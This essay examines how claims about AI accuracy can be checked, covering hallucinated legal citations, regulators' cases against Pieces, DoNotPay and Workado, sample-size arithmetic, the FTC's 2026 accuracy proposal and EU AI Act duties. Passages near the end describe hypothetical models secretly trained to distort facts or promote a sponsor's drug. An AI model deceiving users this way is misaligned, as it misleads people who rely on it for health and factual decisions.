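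Howe said that a member of his staff had uploaded court documents to Westlaw's CoCounsel to produce a first draft, and that he had then worked on the draft for six hours. He admitted that AI had produced the three false quotations and that he had not verified them properly. The court refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and sent its opinion to the authorities that could discipline him. His client had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

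The decision shows that grounding a tool in a legal database does not keep false quotations out of a brief, but not how often the tool produces them. The judges relied on Howe's account and did not test the program, and their opinion doesn't compare CoCounsel's draft with the version he filed. They also cited the Stanford study as a warning about tools from trusted providers, but that study tested other products, and it tested them on research questions rather than drafting briefs.

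It is also hard to tell from court cases whether specialised tools are safer than chatbots. Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that people whose filings contained hallucinations had most often used chatbots. But Hicks cites a survey in which most legal professionals used general-purpose AI at work, so chatbots might appear most often because more people use them.

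Some lawyers may not know what their tools do. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes fake citations in eight filings by outside lawyers for the insurer State Farm. The lawyer who used the AI platform said she had believed it was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations itself, but both beliefs were wrong.

### What makes a product claim checkable

An outsider can check a seller's claim about accuracy only if the seller defines what counts as an error and describes the test questions. A tool that misreads real cases but never invents any is "hallucination-free" only if misreadings don't count as errors. The questions matter because a tool might score 90% on routine ones and 42% on hard ones.

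If researchers publish every test question, a vendor could fix the answers to those questions without fixing the general weakness. Magesh and colleagues released half of their questions and kept a random half for later tests.

A claim also needs a version and a date. The researchers saw the answers from Lexis+ AI change while they were testing it, so even a correct figure can expire within weeks. Finally, outsiders need access to the product. The claims in this dispute meet these conditions to different degrees:

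| | LexisNexis: linked citations are hallucination-free | Thomson Reuters: about 90% accurate | Magesh and colleagues: 17% to 33% hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined error | Implied: the linked document doesn't exist | None given | Yes |
| Stated test set | Not needed, since the claim covers every link | Unpublished | Yes, half of it public |
| Access for outsiders | By subscription or trial | Refused to the researchers at first | Depends on the vendors |
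| Version and date | None given | None given | March to May 2024 |

The narrow promise is fairly easy to check, because a single dead or mismatched link would disprove it. Newer advertising can be harder to check. Thomson Reuters advertises "Fiduciary-Grade AI" in its *AI legal research comparison for small law firms*. In law, a fiduciary is someone bound to act in another person's interest. Without a definition of "Fiduciary-Grade", no test result could show that the product falls short of it.

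Access matters most. A vendor may state that its tool is 90% accurate, define an error, publish its questions and name the version, but outsiders cannot check the figure unless they can run the questions themselves. With a trial account, a firm could also try 100 research questions of its own. If 20 answers were wrong, the claim would be in serious doubt for that firm's kind of work, because a tool that was really 90% accurate would get 20 or more wrong in only about one in 500 such trials.

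Stronger claims take more work to test. To be 95% confident that a tool is wrong less than 1% of the time, a firm would need to check about 300 answers in a row without finding an error. At 15 minutes an answer, that would take a lawyer 75 hours. According to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, even Paul Weiss, a very large firm, spent nearly a year and a half testing one product without arriving at hard figures, because checking the answers was so laborious.

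Small firms can't each repeat that work, so they depend on someone testing the product once and publishing the results. Vendors can prevent such testing even when they sell to anyone who asks. LexisNexis's terms barred automated queries, so the researchers had to paste in every question by hand. Thomson Reuters at first sold its Westlaw tool to law firms but refused access to the people who wanted to test it. A vendor that wants buyers to believe its figures could give independent testers an account, allow automated queries and let them publish whatever they find.

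## Claimed accuracy that regulators found unsupported: Pieces, DoNotPay and Workado

A vendor can refuse outside testing, but it is harder to refuse a regulator who asks for the evidence behind an advertisement. Since 2024, American regulators have asked several AI companies for such evidence under consumer-protection laws much older than chatbots. Pieces Technologies, DoNotPay and Workado all settled, so no court has ruled on whether their claims were true.

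### One severe error in 100,000

Pieces, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records for doctors and nurses. By September 2024 the software had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is the same figure.

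The office of Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton investigated and alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the software's accuracy and safety. In its press release, the office went further and said the investigation had found deceptive claims that put the public interest at risk. But the settlement alleges only that the claims "may have violated" the state's law on deceptive trade practices, as Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* reports. Paxton's office published no error rate of its own, so outsiders can't tell whether the company's figure was wrong, or by how much.

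Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024) quotes the settlement's main terms. If Pieces advertises a metric, it must clearly disclose what the metric means and how the company calculated it, or retain an independent auditor. It must also give every customer documentation of the product's intended purpose, its limitations, and any harmful uses the company knows of or reasonably could know of.

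Pieces paid nothing, although Texas law allowed penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024). Orrick and the company both say the settlement lasts five years. Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG's Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024) adds that the state can demand proof of compliance indefinitely.

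Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024) reports that Pieces denied any wrongdoing and disputed the press release point by point. The company said that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately, that the settlement never mentions safety, and that there was no evidence of any risk to the public. It said the settlement concerned only how it reported errors on a severity scale, which it had spent years building because the industry had no common one.

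The complaint about the press release seems fair, since the state announced more than the company had agreed to. But the lack of a common scale also counts against the advertisement, because a hospital can't know what "severe" means on a seller's own scale unless the seller explains it.

### How many summaries someone would have to check

Suppose reviewers compare summaries with the patients' records and find no severe error. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* summaries chosen at random are all free of severe errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, that chance must be no more than 5%:

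$$(1-p)^n \leq 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

For a rate of 1 in 100,000, *n* is about 300,000. At ten minutes a summary, the review would take 50,000 hours, or 25 people working full time for a year.

A claim that severe errors occur in "below 1 in 1,000" summaries needs much less work to support. About 3,000 summaries without a severe error would be enough, and checking them takes 500 hours. A seller with that result could truthfully advertise that reviewers found no severe errors in 3,000 summaries. The same evidence would not support "below 1 in 100,000", which is a rate a hundred times lower.

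A sample of 300,000 would have been less than 6% of Pieces' 5.4 million summaries. In its reply to Paxton, as Legal Newsline reports it, the company doesn't say how many it had checked. A single hospital could not easily check that many itself. One that produced 30,000 summaries a year would have to check every summary for ten years, so buyers of a product like this depend on the seller's evidence.

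The calculation assumes that reviewers never miss a severe error. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who could open the full source caught about 74% of wrong facts, and people who saw a model's explanation instead caught about 40%. If reviewers catch a share *s* of severe errors, the number of summaries rises to 3/(*ps*). It also rises if the review turns up an error:

| Result of the review | Summaries needed to support "below 1 in 100,000" |
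|---|---|
| No severe error found, and reviewers miss none | 300,000 |
| No severe error found, and reviewers catch 74% | 405,000 |
| No severe error found, and reviewers catch 40% | 750,000 |
| One severe error found, and reviewers miss none | 474,000 |

A company can estimate *s* by planting errors in some summaries and counting how many the reviewers notice, though planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

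A verifier could cut the work. Suppose it flags one summary in 50 and catches 80% of the summaries that contain severe errors. If the company ran it on 375,000 summaries, doctors would read only the 7,500 it flagged, which would take 1,250 hours. But someone would have to measure the 80% catch rate on severe errors, and if the advertised rate were true, all 5.4 million summaries would contain at most about 54 of them. The company would have to resort to planted errors here too.

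The definition of "severe" can matter more than any of this. Suppose a review of 300,000 summaries finds 60 with an error that would have changed the patient's treatment, and none with an error that would have been fatal. The review supports the claim if "severe" means fatal, but the rate is 20 per 100,000 if it means that the error would have changed treatment.

The meaning of an error rate also depends on the unit counted. If a summary contains 30 statements and the company counts errors per statement, "1 per 100,000" could mean an error in one summary out of about 3,300. According to Kelley Drye, the settlement describes a hallucination as output that is "incorrect or misleading", which may not cover omissions. A summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy contains no incorrect statement, and whether it counts as misleading depends on the reviewer. A company should therefore write down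 its definition before the review, as Magesh and colleagues did with their test questions. Otherwise, it can choose the definition that gives the best figure.

A hospital that knew the definition and the method could do this arithmetic itself, so the disclosure terms are more useful to it than a small fine on Pieces would have been. The usefulness of the auditor option depends on what the auditor lets customers see.

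### The evidence has to come first

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices. Under the agency's long-standing substantiation policy, restated in 1984, a seller must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. The FTC reasons that an advertisement stating a fact also implies that the seller has grounds for it, so a seller without evidence misleads buyers even if the claim later turns out to be true.

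The FTC can therefore ask a seller for its evidence and act if there isn't enough, without having to prove that the product fails. This puts the cost of testing on the seller, which has the product, knows how it works and profits from the claim. The rule doesn't compensate customers who act on a wrong answer. They would need to bring a claim like the one against Air Canada.

If an advertisement mentions particular evidence, such as "clinical tests show", the seller must have that evidence. Otherwise the FTC weighs several things:

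- the type of claim and the type of product;
- the harm if the claim is false and the benefit if it is true;
- the cost of getting the evidence;
- how much evidence experts in the field would consider reasonable.

A company therefore needs less evidence to advertise a chatbot that recommends films than one that recommends drug doses. I don't think the cost of 50,000 hours of review excuses a company from proving a figure like Pieces', because the company chose the figure and could have advertised one it could afford to prove.

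### A robot lawyer that nobody compared with lawyers

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to an online service that it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The service offered to draft legal documents and help people sue without hiring anyone. The FTC brought a case against the company in September 2024 as part of Operation AI Comply, a campaign against deceptive AI claims (PPC Land, *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*, 2026). According to the complaint, DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's, and had not retained any lawyers.

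"Robot lawyer" is mainly a claim about usefulness, so a low hallucination rate would not have been enough to support it. A letter to a landlord can be accurate in every sentence and still fail because it relies on the wrong law or goes to the wrong person.

A fair test would give the same problems to the service and to lawyers, then have other lawyers grade the results without knowing who wrote what. If the lawyers' work is good enough 70% of the time and the service is equally good, the test needs about 260 problems to have an 80% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that the service is less than ten percentage points worse. That is far fewer than 300,000 because the claim is about how often the work is good enough, which is not a rare event. Vals AI's later comparison of other legal products with lawyers used 200 questions.

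DoNotPay settled without admitting the allegations. The order is dated 14 January 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). The order required the company to pay $193,000 and to tell people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal features. It also bars DoNotPay from advertising that its service performs like a human professional unless it has evidence.

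The payment looks small beside the cost of the test. If a lawyer spends two hours on each problem, a grader spends half an hour on each of the 520 answers, and both charge $300 an hour, the test costs $234,000. On those assumptions, a company would save money by skipping the test and paying the settlement, even if the FTC were certain to catch it. The order itself is probably the stronger deterrent, because violating it brings separate penalties.

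### A detector advertised at 98%

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. It advertised the tool as 98% accurate and said it had used blog posts, Wikipedia entries and other material to develop it. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that the model behind the tool was effective only on academic writing, and that its accuracy on general text was 53%.

CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors' capabilities* gives more detail from the complaint. Workado took the model from Hugging Face, a public repository, and did not build or train it. The model's developers had trained it only on academic text and only to recognise ChatGPT's writing. Their own test data, which Workado could have read before it advertised anything, showed 53.2% accuracy on other kinds of text.

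The 53.2% is the share of AI-written texts that the model correctly classified. Its overall accuracy also depends on how often it misclassifies human writing as AI-written. If half of the texts came from AI and the model never made that mistake, it would be right about 77% of the time, well above a coin toss. If it wrongly flagged 47% of the human texts, it would be right about 53% of the time.

Neither version rescues the advertisement. Let *x* be the share of texts written by AI, and suppose the detector never wrongly accuses a person. Its accuracy is then

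$$0.532\,x + (1 - x) = 1 - 0.468\,x$$

which reaches 98% only if *x* is below about 4.3%. A program that labelled every text as human would score over 95% on such a collection. The missing number, the rate of false accusations, is also the one that matters most to a student or freelance writer whom the tool accuses. That person never saw the advertisement and had no part in choosing the tool.

The FTC approved the final order by three votes to none in August 2025. Workado, which did not admit wrongdoing, must:

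- make no claim about how well its AI detectors work unless the claim is not misleading and the company has competent and reliable evidence at the time;
- keep that evidence;
- email eligible customers about the settlement;
- file a compliance report after one year and then annually for three more.

The FTC drafted the email, which includes the sentence "The FTC says we didn't have proof to back up those claims." The FTC's announced terms include no payment, but each later violation of the order could cost up to $53,088.

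The order requires Workado to have evidence whenever it makes or repeats a claim. CyberScoop reads this as requiring new tests for each claim, but the wording it quotes seems to allow old evidence if experts still consider it timely. Evidence of a detector's accuracy goes out of date quickly, however. A test on ChatGPT's writing from 2023 is a poor guide to whether the tool can recognise text from GPT-6.2 Astra.

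### False, unsupported and unverifiable claims

The FTC called the 98% claim "false, misleading, or non-substantiated", a phrase that covers different faults. A claim can also be too vague for any evidence to count against it:

| Fault | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False | The evidence contradicts the claim | A detector is 98% accurate on general text |
| Unsupported | The seller lacks adequate evidence, though the claim may be true | A chatbot does a lawyer's job as well as a lawyer |
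| Unverifiable | No possible test result would show that the claim is wrong | A product is "safe for clinical use", with no stated use, harm or error rate |

The state alleged that Pieces' figure was probably false but published no measurement that contradicts it. An outsider could not have tested the figure, because there was no public definition of "severe". Once the company discloses the definition and the method, a hospital can at least ask whether the evidence is sufficient.

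Unverifiable claims may be the safest for a seller. American law mostly ignores puffery, meaning boasts that no reasonable buyer would take literally. Sayyed (2026), in *Sayyed Comments FTC AI Policy Statement*, argues that much AI marketing would count as puffery under the FTC's 1983 policy on deception. If so, a company that publishes a precise error rate takes a legal risk that a competitor avoids by calling its product "trusted". If regulators pursue only numerical claims, companies could respond by publishing fewer of them.

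Regulators don't have to accept every vague phrase as puffery, however. Hospital staff who read "safe for clinical use" in a brochure will reasonably assume somebody tested the product in a clinic. Regulators can treat the phrase as an implied claim that this testing took place and ask for the results.

A claim of safety also needs different evidence from a claim of accuracy, because safety depends on what people do with the output. Suppose 10 summaries in 100,000 contain an error that would change a patient's treatment, and doctors notice six of them in time, so four patients get the wrong treatment. If doctors check less carefully because a brochure calls the software safe, that number could rise to ten without any change in the software.

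A seller could replace the phrase with a statement such as "Two doctors compared 30,000 summaries with the full records and found none with an error that would have changed treatment." If the doctors missed nothing, that result supports a rate of such errors below 1 in 10,000 by the earlier formula. To show that the summaries are safe, the seller would also have to study doctors using them in their ordinary work.

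### The FTC's proposal on "suppression of accuracy"

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a statement applying the law on deception to how companies design their models. Companies that distort outputs to pursue undisclosed ideological aims could be deceiving their customers, according to the proposal (FTC, 2026). President Trump had ordered such a statement in December 2025, and both sitting commissioners voted to seek comments on it.

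The argument starts from AI companies' advertised promise that their products aim for the best and most accurate answer they can give, which customers have come to expect. If a company secretly trains a model to put another aim first, the product no longer matches that promise. PPC Land describes an FTC example in which a developer trains a model to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices" in the facts and doesn't tell users.

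A company could avoid liability by disclosing the other aim clearly and prominently. A line in the terms of service would not be enough, and the notice would have to be more prominent the further the product departs from what people expect.

The proposal doesn't treat ordinary hallucinations as deception when they result from a model's technical limits. It would therefore do little to help a parent who gets a wrong dose from a pharmacy's assistant, or a lawyer who gets an invented case. The FTC does give people's failure to check as a reason for concern, citing a Forbes column about Anthropic's research for the figure that over 90% of users don't fact-check AI outputs further.

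In the proposal, the FTC also argues that Colorado's AI law, which concerns discrimination in automated decisions, could push companies to alter accurate outputs to avoid liability. The FTC says federal law overrides a state law that would require a company to deceive its customers.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, asked the FTC to withdraw the whole statement. In a joint comment, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) argue that the statement violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech by making a government agency the judge of which outputs are accurate. Under the same policy, they argue, a newspaper that promised the truth but had an undisclosed slant would have to change its editing or print a disclaimer that satisfied the government. In 2004, the FTC declined to take up a similar case over Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced",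 according to Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026).

The three groups also deny that the FTC can override state law with a policy statement, which has no legal force. They say the proposal is so vague that officials could use it to pressure companies informally. EFF notes the FTC's concession that the "exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw."

The joint comment's strongest objection is that the proposal falls short of the FTC's own substantiation rule, which requires advertisers to have evidence for their claims. The proposal relies on a claim about what consumers expect from AI, but according to the comment it cites no survey, study of consumer understanding or complaint data.

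The groups support the cases against DoNotPay and Workado, where the problem was a claim about the product and the remedy was to stop making that claim. They argue that the proposal would instead make a company rebuild its product to fit the FTC's reading of its advertising, or publish a disclaimer. They suggest that developers use benchmark results to back up the claims they already choose to make.

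R Street, a free-market think tank, agrees with the FTC that a patchwork of state AI laws is a problem. But Purnell and Thierer (2026), in *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"*, reject federal policing of model outputs. They argue that officials enforcing the policy would have to compare each company's stated ideology with its model's outputs, and that later administrations would use that power against views they dislike. Purnell and Thierer liken chatbots to video games, whose makers don't have to announce their politics before a sale.

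The warning about later administrations seems right to me, but the comparison with games seems much weaker. People don't use a game to find out how much medicine to take or when to register to vote. A company that sold a health chatbot as impartial while secretly promoting a sponsor's drug would be deceiving people about something that matters to them. But the FTC could already act against it, because the company would have made a false claim about its product. The new theory mainly adds cases where nobody made a specific false claim, and the free-speech objection is strongest in those cases.

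Comments on the FTC's proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) closed on 31 July 2026. A month later the official record still listed it as a proposal, and no final version seems to have followed. Even a final version would only state how the FTC intends to apply existing law. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) describes a policy statement as normally the least binding form of agency guidance.

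### Europe's duty to declare accuracy

American law doesn't require sellers to say how accurate their products are, but they must be able to support any accuracy claims they make. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires disclosure for systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 15, providers must design these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and must state that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. They must also keep technical documentation, including dated and signed test reports, which the authorities can demand. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

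In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these duties. For the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and education, the start moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already need outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The duties will not apply to every product that makes bold claims. The Act's entry on justice covers systems that assist judges or help resolve disputes, so a "robot lawyer" for consumers would probably fall outside it. A text detector might be covered if a company sold it to catch students cheating in exams. Software like Pieces' would be covered if EU law treated it as a medical device that needs outside assessment. That classification depends on what the seller says the software is for.

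The Act also does not set a single measure of accuracy. Until technical standards define one, a provider could declare a "severe hallucination rate" on its own scale. But the provider would need to have its test reports on file before selling the product, and an official who inspected them could see how many summaries someone had checked. The hospital would see only the declared figure and the instructions, so it would still depend on an official to inspect the reports.
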